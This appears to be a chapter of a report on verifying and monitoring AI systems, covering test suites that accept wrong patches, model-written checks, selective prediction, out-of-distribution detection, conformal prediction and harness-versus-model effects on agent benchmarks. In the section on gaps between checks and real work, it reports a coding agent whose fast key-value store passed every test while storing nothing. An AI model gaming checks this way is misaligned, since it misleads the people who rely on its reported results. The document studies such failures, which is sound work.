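Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter, but it can still require an expert. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which concerns a result in quantum computing theory, an author of the original mathematics and the project team read the main theorem and every definition it depends on. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool in which an ordinary program determines whether a proof is complete, while a language model compares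 the formal statement with the one in the paper, so the comparison is only as reliable as the model.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten earlier OpenAI results and found no confirmed error in a main result. One apparent error came from the review process, where software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol and changed the probability of failure into the probability of success.

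Few narrow systems can use a proof checker, because few jobs have a complete formal description of success. An airline, for example, can't easily define in formal terms what makes a reply to a customer helpful.

### Test suites that accept wrong patches

Coding agents mostly rely on test suites, which check a program's behaviour on selected inputs. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues, uses tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. Those tests can miss mistakes that an agent makes but the developers didn't.

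Resolving one issue required changing how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so a password stored as a number has to be converted first. The original test used only the password "secret". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that passed this test without the conversion.

To find weaknesses in the existing tests, a language model first wrote new tests for relevant lines of code that the existing ones never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch any that still passed. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

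These scores give a rough estimate of f. If the stronger tests are right, 37.8% of the top agent's patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted wrong patches equal to 16.6% of all its patches, so f was about 44%. That is much higher than the 20% in the first example, probably because a strong agent's mistakes tend to be subtle. A verifier's f therefore depends on which model's errors it is checking, and a test suite that catches a weak model's crude mistakes may do worse after the team upgrades the model.

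The estimate could be too high, because stronger tests can also reject correct work. Wu and colleagues note that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the SWE-ABS team found added tests that depended on details of the reference patch. The team revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but some may remain.

An earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), covered 877 passing patches from three systems. SWE-bench had run only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). The researchers also generated inputs that made 260 patches behave differently from the developers' fixes. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may be a valid alternative,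 and a vague issue description may not specify which behaviour is right.

The software that reads test logs can also be faulty. Wu and colleagues report that in another audit, UTBoost, fixing this software changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches before anyone added a test.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

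METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used that 68% as the baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, agents scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests.

Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards, which the tests weren't designed to measure. So the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

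The human baseline matters for any system that uses people as verifiers. If all 47 merged patches were acceptable, the maintainers' s was only about 0.68. Some of their objections may have been reasonable, since standards change, but one reviewer's verdict is not a perfect measure of quality.

### Checks written by models

Many tasks come without tests, so a developer may have a model write the check too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, studied how much the quality of these checks depends on the harness. They ran the same model, GLM-5.2, in seven existing coding harnesses and in their own, also called Veritas. In each harness, the model had no access to the reference solution or to any attempts at the task, and had to write a program to judge later attempts.

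The researchers compared the programs' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers, after removing tasks on which they found the official verdicts unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A missing verdict counted as a wrong one.

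| Benchmark | Lowest of seven harnesses | Highest of seven | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.164 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.396 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | −0.043 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | −0.201 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

On τ²-bench, changing only the harness moved agreement from 0.16 to 0.73. Veritas's lead over the best existing harness is much smaller. It is also less certain, because the researchers ran each configuration once, on at most 138 tasks per benchmark. They had also used the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks while designing Veritas. With another model, GPT-5.6-sol, the existing harness Codex CLI did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two.

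Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding harness: a list of the evidence that the check will receive, a searchable library of rules that tasks leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. According to the list, the model should give more weight to the final state of a database than to what an agent wrote. In one customer-service run, the database contained no record of identity verification. The Veritas check rejected the run, but a check from an ordinary harness accepted it because a date of birth appeared in the conversation.

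More information could also make checks worse. With the other additions but without the nine principles, agreement on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 of the same harness with no additions. The model wrote more requirements into its checks and rejected more correct work. Even the full version of Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. A retry loop with such a check would send back most correct work.

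Some harnesses failed mainly because they didn't produce a working check. On Terminal-Bench, the harness pi had the highest agreement of any on the attempts it judged, at 0.671, but it produced no verdict for 67 of 189 attempts, and its overall score was 0.048.

Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers tended to accept wrong work. If a faulty official verdict got past their filter, a stricter and better check would have lost points for disagreeing with it. Most of the attempts in the study were also artificial, such as reference solutions with one part removed, and real agents' mistakes may be harder to detect.

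If the same model writes both the work and the check, it can misread an ambiguous request the same way twice. The work would then pass a check that tests for the wrong behaviour.

### Three gaps between passing a check and doing the job

A check compares work with written requirements under assumed conditions, and both the requirements and the assumptions can be wrong. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three gaps through which bad work can pass. In the second, "model" means a description of the conditions of use, not a trained network.

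| Gap | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | What people want and what they wrote down | Nobody states that a database must keep its data after a crash |
| Model gap | The assumed conditions and the real ones | A test uses a stand-in for an outside service and ignores its usage limits |
| Evaluation gap | The stated requirements and what the check enforces | No test triggers a timing error that the requirements forbid |

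Systems optimised against a check may satisfy it without doing the task. One coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. Its version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data. The benchmark generated its test values from a starting number, so the program kept only that number and recalculated the values when needed. This was possible because the requirements left out the need to store whatever a client supplied, and because the test values were predictable in a way that real customers' data are not.

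A formal proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every case that the requirements and assumed conditions allow. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed in a changing world. People often find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to state a rule against it, and they think of some requirements only after using the system. A more detailed description of the world helps, but someone still has to consider what it leaves out.

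Some tightly bounded tasks can be tested exhaustively. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, has only 65,536 possible input pairs, each with a known correct output. Engineers can therefore certify that it adds correctly, although its speed and power use would need separate requirements. Some narrow AI systems come closer to this than a general assistant does, but if a distribution shift brings conditions that a system's tests didn't include, those tests don't establish that it will work correctly under them.

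Krentsel and colleagues also warn that adding automated reviewers may not help if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. By the acceptance formula with p = 0.1, two independent verifiers, each with s = 0.95 and f = 0.2, would together accept only 4% of wrong work, and about 71% of accepted work would be correct. If both missed the same errors, that share would stay near 35%.

However, the warning is about guarantees and doesn't measure how often reviewers fail. Krentsel and colleagues expect that a human expert would reject a key-value store that stores nothing, regardless of the written requirements. A second model might also reject it if it had information about what such programs are for.

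Their main remedy is to use evidence from deployment to correct the requirements and tests as well as the faulty program. For the key-value store, developers would add the missing storage requirement, test with unpredictable values and release the new version to a small group first. If a customer finds that the date-repair agent has swapped the day and month in a date that was already correct, the team should fix the date and also add the case to the test suite, so that the next patch with the same mistake fails the tests.

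## Recognising unfamiliar cases and handing them to people

Many narrow systems have no test suite or proof checker to catch their mistakes. An X-ray classifier can't compare its answer with the right diagnosis, because nobody knows the diagnosis yet. Its operators can still let it answer only the cases it will probably get right. Researchers call this selective prediction:

1. Score each case by how far the model's answer can be trusted.
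2. Act on the answer if the score is above a threshold.
3. Hand every other case to a person.

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and the remaining error is how often those answers are wrong. In a 2017 result, an image classifier reached 2% error at 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five. Several recent papers cite this result, including *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026).

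In an example with invented numbers, a model handles 1,000 familiar cases and then 1,000 cases after a distribution shift. Its rule hands 200 cases from each set to people.

| | Familiar cases | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 300 |
| Errors among the 200 handed over | 70 | 80 |
| Errors among the 800 answered | 30 | 220 |
| Remaining error | 3.75% | 27.5% |

Handing over 200 cases at random would catch about 20 errors before the shift and 60 after it. The score therefore catches 50 more errors than random selection before the shift, but only 20 more after it. Coverage is 80% both times, so reviewers can't tell from their workload that anything has changed.

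### Setting the threshold

A threshold that worked on past cases may have done so by chance. If a model makes no mistakes on 30 accepted cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With 100 such cases, the limit is 3%. Careful methods use this upper limit rather than the observed error rate to set the threshold.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied such a method to a classifier with 93% accuracy on small photos of ten kinds of object, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, a confidence-based score let the model answer 85% of the test images, with an error rate of 2.05%. With only 250 images, a score based on distance from earlier examples could not certify any threshold.

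The certificate for a threshold holds only if new cases come from the same source as the cases used to set it. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested certified thresholds with a target error rate of 10% on small language models that choose from a list of options. Under various shifts, thresholds on the model's highest probability missed the target in 5–15 of 27 tests. Thresholds on a score that combined several signals, and was trained on errors under two other shifts, missed it in 3–5. The certificate allowed a 10% chance of failure, so about three misses would be unsurprising even without a shift.

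### Why a wrong answer can get a good score

The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier usually turns raw scores for its labels into probabilities that add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the raw scores. For a classifier of cats and dogs, raw scores of 12 and 10 give "cat" a probability of 88%. Raw scores of 2 and 0 also give 88%, although they suggest a poor match with both labels.

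Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the image has features that separate the two. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Confidence can also be low on familiar images, for instance when a photo contains several objects and more than one label is right.

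A second kind of score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. This works only if the network has learned features that set the new input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that did not require it to tell cats from dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Distance scores can also raise false alarms. Saeed and colleagues left distance out of their risk score because their model often got distant inputs wrong under some shifts but handled them easily under others.

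A third approach is to compare several models, or several samples from one model, and hand a case to a person when they disagree. Disagreement can signal an unfamiliar input because copies of a model trained from different random seeds can behave very differently on such inputs. But copies that have all learned the same shortcut will give the same wrong answer. More training data of the familiar kind can make this problem worse, because it leaves less room for the models to differ. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection declined as the training set grew. Samples from a language model can also agree and be wrong, as GPT-4.1-mini's did on many vague programming tasks. Recent agents have made little progress in ranking cases by how likely they are to fail on them.

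However, a model can get unfamiliar inputs right. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they used its confidence scores to screen out unfamiliar inputs, over 95% of the examples from a second dataset passed. The task was the same in both datasets, so the model may have answered many of these examples correctly, even though letting them through looks like a failure of detection. When images come from a new camera or hospital, a model that copes with the change is more useful than one that flags every image. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images lowered its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar ones by over 10%.

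### Detectors that work on one dataset and fail on another

Newer detectors often use a vision-language model such as CLIP and need only the names of the familiar classes. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 datasets of familiar images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, every detector accepted more than 80% of unfamiliar images on at least one dataset. In a separate comparison, changing only the vision-language model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 settings.

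Some detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best label, while others measure how far that label stands out from the rest. On a set of bird photos, a detector of the first kind accepted 2% of unfamiliar images and one of the second kind accepted 23%. On ImageNet, the second kind did better. De la Jara and colleagues therefore considered both kinds of evidence alongside the original detector's score and used whichever gave the least favourable result. This cut the share of unfamiliar images that one detector accepted from 42.6% to 30.5% on average.

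Shortcuts make unfamiliar images harder to detect, because these images may contain the cue that the model relies on. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 12 detection methods on such images. The table gives each method's AUC as a percentage, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The researchers' own method, SPROD, represents each class by several typical points, including some for training images that a first pass misclassified, and measures an image's distance to the nearest point.

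| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Highest probability | Nearest training images | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of bird | Backgrounds without birds | 62.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Two hair colours | Bald men | 46.0% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| City and country cars | Backgrounds without cars | 38.5% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| 24 animals | Other animals, similar backgrounds | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
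| 100 ImageNet classes | Shortcut cues without the object | 83.1% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

On the car images, 38.5% means the model was more often confident about a scene without a car than about a real car. Strengthening the link between background and bird type from 50% to 90% generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on the model's output. Fine-tuning the network on the bird images also tended to harm detection, which is a concern for teams that specialise a general model. Even SPROD accepted 49% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

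Distance did much better than confidence on three of these five tests, but Gogulapati found that confidence was better at detecting errors on familiar photos, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.82 for distance. Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting ordinary mistakes, so an operator who needs both kinds of detector has to test each one.

### Does improving one measure improve the others?

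In a project funded by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a Stanford team compared more than 500 vision models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. The team measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly shifted data, detection of very different data, calibration, and resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

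Almost every change to training improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly shifted data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar images. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that stays accurate on images from a new camera will also recognise a new type of tumour as unfamiliar.

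Starting from a broadly trained model was the main exception. It raised the combined reliability score by more than 10%, mostly by improving robustness, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. The methods that improved a single measure rarely harmed the others, so a team could combine several of them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a target of 90%, a simple version works as follows:

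1. Take 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and call the 90th smallest q.
3. For a new case, output every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. One X-ray might get only "healthy", while a less clear one gets both "healthy" and "ill" and goes to a doctor.

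The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With n labelled cases and a permitted failure rate of α, the rule takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest number, where the brackets mean rounding up.

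The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it doesn't apply to single-label answers on their own. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an extreme example with two labels. If 90% of the sets contain both labels and the other 10% contain only the wrong one, the 90% target is met even though all the single-label answers are wrong. In their skin-lesion data, sets for common moles contained the right label more often than the target, while sets for melanoma contained it less often.

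Averages across sites can also mislead. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows that too many misses at one hospital can cancel out too few at another.

Under a distribution shift, the new case is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, so the argument no longer holds. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using predictions of the noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, the method covered 90.2% of familiar cases but only 82.2% after they changed the mix of inputs.

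They restored the guarantee by weighting each labelled case by q(x)/p(x), as in the earlier correction of the training error. Coverage returned to 90.8% with the true weights and was 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled inputs. This weighted version has become the standard tool for covariate shift, according to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026). The method depends on the same conditions as the earlier correction, and its formal guarantee also requires the true weights.

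Weighting also makes the result less certain. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight, to estimate how many equally weighted cases the data are equivalent to. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 photos show night but half the images in use do, so the 10,000 photos are equivalent to only about 40.

Failures can be severe when the shift is unknown. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for a kidney-disease model fell from 0.97 to 0.22 on another patient population. On that population, some models still gave nearly every patient a single label, which was wrong for about three quarters of them. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage on tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals by recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from those hospitals, so the remedy was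 again to collect local labels.

### Monitoring after deployment

Operators can watch for a shift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, for example in image brightness or patients' ages. This needs no labels and can raise an alarm within hours. But it can't detect a concept shift, such as the effect of rooftop solar panels on electricity demand.

Input monitors also raise alarms about changes that do little harm. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Conformal coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Three standard monitors detected a shift in all eight, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the size of the drop. Models for two of the worst-affected tasks depended mainly on a document's ID number, and only about 2%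 of those numbers appeared in both periods. Knowing which inputs a model relies on can therefore help an operator judge how serious an alarm is.

Monitoring the model's outputs catches some shifts that input monitors miss. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of labels in the last 50 predictions with the usual mix. This comparison detected 95–99% of the changes in label frequency that monitors of confidence and internal features missed. It would not detect a model that began to mistake two labels for each other equally often, because the total for each label would stay the same.

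Counting visible failures is less dependable. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, induced failures in models that draw a box around a person. One model drew no box in 98% of its failures on familiar kinds of photo, but in only 13% of its failures on street scenes from a moving vehicle, where the rest were boxes in the wrong place. Several other models, though not all, changed in the same direction. An alarm for missing boxes would therefore have been much less useful on the street scenes.

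Comparing predictions with the true outcomes measures errors directly, but the outcomes may arrive late. If the invented system above receives 100 cases a day, it makes 22 unreviewed errors each day after the shift. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, it will make 660 of these errors before the first day's predictions can be checked.

If only the 200 cases handed to people get checked answers, the operator learns nothing about the 800 that the model answered alone. The operator can fix this by auditing a random sample of the model's answers. In a sample of 50, a reviewer would find about two errors before the shift and 14 after it, a difference large enough to notice.

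### The person who receives the case

Handing a case to a person removes an error only if the person gets it right. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of the 200 familiar cases they receive. They make 20 errors and the model makes 30 on the cases it keeps, so the whole system makes 50, half as many as the model alone. After the shift, the same reviewers would only reduce the number of errors from 300 to 240, because they never see most of the cases the model gets wrong.

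Reviewers may also rely too much on the model. The model got 70 of the 200 familiar cases wrong. If reviewers see its answers first and approve half of the wrong ones, 35 of those errors remain even if reviewers make no other mistakes, and the system's total rises to 65 errors. Asking reviewers to record their own answer first would prevent simple copying, but it takes more time.

Human reviewers make mistakes, as a Waymo remote assistant did about a school bus's signals. People can also fail to use good advice, as many members of the public did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. The trial shows that a team has to test the person and the model together, but it doesn't show how a radiologist would use a model's advice, because the participants weren't clinicians.

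Reviewers' workload limits how much a stricter threshold can help. A shift can affect many cases at once, as happened to Waymo during San Francisco's power cut, so reviewers may fall behind when they are needed most.

Where there is enough time, a person and a model can both judge every case, and a second person can decide the cases where they disagree. If each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases and are both wrong on 1%. If they make the same errors, they never disagree, and all of those errors go undetected. People and vision models tended to make different mistakes on distorted photos, which favours this arrangement, but an operator would need to measure how often both are wrong on the same cases in the system's own work.

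## How much comes from the model and how much from its surroundings

A team with an unreliable system can replace the model or change what surrounds it. To find out which matters more, researchers have to run the same models in several harnesses on the same tasks. Most such studies cover only the harness, not the limits on the system or the people who review its work.

On public leaderboards, the harness looks almost as important as the model. Hu and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python issues. The best harness scored 19.4 points higher than the worst when the model was fixed, and the best Claude model scored 22.8 points higher than the worst when the harness was fixed.

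But each figure is the gap between the best and worst entries submitted, and such gaps grow with the number of entries. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two entries and 3.1 for ten. The gap between models also depends on how old the weakest one is. Submitters choose which pairs of model and harness to enter, and they may have tuned a harness for one model or given that model more computation. Many possible pairs are missing, so nobody can check whether the best harness for one model is also the best for another.

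### Four models in four harnesses

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired four models with four general-purpose harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) and tested the pairs on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks cover only three models because the fourth couldn't process images. Every pair got the same tasks, tool permissions and resource limits, but each harness kept its own prompts, interfaces and rules for stopping. Each pair attempted every task four times. The study produced 52,168 runs in total, including runs of two fixed reference systems and runs under some harder conditions.

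The scores for two of the models and two of the harnesses show why the question has no simple answer. They are average success rates on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 difficult issues.

| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Change with OpenCode (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.11% | 32.22% | −3.89 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.56% | 62.78% | +32.22 |

If OpenCode helped both models equally, the two changes would be the same. They differ by 32.22 − (−3.89) = 36.11 points, which statisticians call the interaction contrast. (It equals DeepSeek's score with Codex CLI only by coincidence.)

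If a team moves from DeepSeek in Codex CLI to MiniMax in OpenCode, its score rises by 26.67 points. If it changes the harness first, the score falls by 3.89 points and then rises by 30.56 with the new model, so the model appears to account for the whole gain. If it changes the model first, the score falls by 5.55 points and then rises by 32.22 with the new harness, so the harness appears to account for it. Both calculations are correct, so no single percentage of the gain can be attributed to the harness.

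The sample is small and unusual. It contains all 45 SWE-bench Verified issues that annotators expected to take an experienced developer at least an hour, and 22 of them come from one project, Django. With OpenCode, DeepSeek succeeded in 7 fewer of its 180 runs, which could easily be chance, while MiniMax succeeded in 58 more. A cautious estimate, which treats the four runs of each task as one, puts the standard error of the interaction contrast at about 14 points. The interaction is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It is also one of the largest of the 36 such contrasts possible with four models and four harnesses, so the results for all 16 model-harness pairs give a fairer picture.

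### Dividing up the variation

Let y be the average score of model m in harness h. It splits into four parts:

y = μ + α + β + γ.

Here μ is the average score over all pairs, α is the model's average minus μ, and β is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction, γ, is the rest of the pair's score. Squaring α, β and γ and summing each over all pairs gives three sums that add up to the total variation in scores.

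Zhang and colleagues published this division for LOCA-Bench. The remaining rows come from applying the same calculation to their average scores on the other five benchmarks. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Benchmark | Work | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Services for a simulated customer | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 58% | 13% | 29% |
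| SWE-bench-45 | Difficult software issues | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| ClawMark | Office work over several simulated days | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| AgentSkillOS | Choosing skills and producing files | 11% | 58% | 31% |
| LOCA-Bench | Long tasks with a lot of information to track | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The harness's own share ranges from 3% to 67% across tests that used almost the same models and exactly the same harnesses. The figure for VitaBench is probably low because the researchers turned off the harnesses' own tools for files, commands and browsing. Every agent could act only through the benchmark's business functions, which left the harnesses fewer ways to differ.

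On LOCA-Bench, by contrast, Codex CLI was the best harness for every model, partly because more of its runs finished. With the model Kimi K2.7, only 6 of 300 runs in Codex CLI ended in a runtime error, compared with 120 to 251 in the other harnesses, mostly because of timeouts.

These shares also contain some random variation between runs. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured it separately by running five models in five harnesses three times each on 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the total variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and random variation for 18%. On one group of tasks where agents rarely succeeded, random variation accounted for 40%, more than the model did.

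The answer also depends on which models researchers include. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model across all five models. Across only the three main models, the ratio was 1.45, which made the harness look more important than the model.

### Finishing a task without doing it

Zhang and colleagues also measured valid completion, the share of runs that ended normally and left a result the grader could score, right or wrong. The table shows Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark, where scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

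| Harness | Valid completion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 11.96 |
| Pi CLI | 99.25% | 11.93 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.36 |
| DeepAgents | 53.25% | 58.65 |

Codex CLI finished every run but did very little of the work, so an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have picked it. DeepAgents got nearly a third of its score from runs that ended abnormally, because work done before an interruption could still earn credit.

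The researchers tested whether the cause was empty replies, in which the model's reasoning described an action it was about to take but the reply contained no action or text. These occurred in 40.5% of runs with Pi CLI, 6.75% with Codex CLI and none with the other two harnesses. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other runs in the same harness, so empty replies explain very little of the problem. The problem comes from combining Kimi with these two harnesses, although the cause is still unknown. Kimi did well elsewhere, and the two other models tested on ClawMark scored above 52 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI.

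*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer cause for part of such a mismatch. It tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose, which has no dedicated tool for reading text files. In 261 inspected runs with Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, all but one of them attempts to read a file. Other models opened the files through Goose's command line. Qwen's calls to nonexistent tools occurred on only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In some other runs, it worked out what to do but never wrote its plan or files.

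Harnesses can also differ mainly in how often the agent submits an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks in Wang and colleagues' study, answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered under every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. For those tasks, a developer might gain more by making sure the agent submits an answer than by improving its reasoning.

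### A job on which the harness hardly matters

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models in five harnesses on 150 filing tasks. Each agent sorted a few dozen notes, issue comments or design excerpts into folders, and was scored on agreement with the original folder structure. The models' average scores spanned 27.2 points, while the harnesses' average effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points. Three identical runs of one pair of model and harness differed by up to 0.4 points, so most of the harness effects are close to noise. When the variation is divided up as before, the model accounts for about 98% of it.

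This is probably because the tasks require little from a harness. The collections are small, and an agent only needs to read, search and move files. A typical error was keeping a proposal's excerpts together but filing them under the wrong owning group. The excerpts never named the correct group, so a better search tool couldn't have found it. The wide range of models also matters. Without GPT-6.1 Sol, which was far ahead of the rest, the models' averages would span only 16.3 points.

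*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But its formula includes no interaction terms, and averaging across benchmarks can cancel out large harness effects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Codex CLI was the best harness for all four models on LOCA-Bench and the worst for two of the three models tested on AgentSkillOS.

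Changing the harness can have little effect on success but a large effect on cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that it changed the pass rate by at most 8 points but token costs by a factor of 40.

### Do better models make harnesses unimportant?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its benefit should shrink as models improve. Hu and colleagues found support for this in software issue repair. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the harness OpenHands beat a minimal harness by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.47 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet.

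Part of the decline was unavoidable, because the newer model left fewer failures to fix. In the minimal harness, it failed on 35.1% of tasks, compared with 47.2% for the older model. But OpenHands' gain also fell as a share of those failures, from 29% to 16%, so having fewer failures to fix doesn't explain the whole decline. These figures come from leaderboard entries, which have the same selection problems as before.

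Hu and colleagues' own experiments are better controlled, but their results are less clear. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 issues, once in the minimal harness and once in OpenCode. With the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.00 points (18 issues) for the weakest to 2.67 points (8 issues) for the strongest, a change that could be due to chance. With the DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and only 0.6 points for the strongest.

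Open-ended work showed a different pattern. In ProgramBench, where agents have to rebuild whole programs, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in the minimal harness. In GitTaskBench, which gives agents varied tasks built around existing code, the benefit also appeared only once models reached a certain strength. The same two models show the contrast between kinds of work:

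| Model | OpenCode's lead on issue repair (points) | OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.67 | 8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.34 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that issue repair follows a fairly fixed procedure, usually changes only a few files, and may have featured heavily in recent training, so a strong model can manage with just a command line. Rebuilding a program is a much larger task, and a weak model may not use the harness's extra tools well enough to benefit. A harness can therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong models on one task and widen it on another.

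*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that for long tasks and comparable frontier models, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does. This argument depends largely on the models being comparable, since models chosen for their similar ability will tend to have similar scores. But buyers often choose between a few such leading models, and for them the choice of harness may well matter more.

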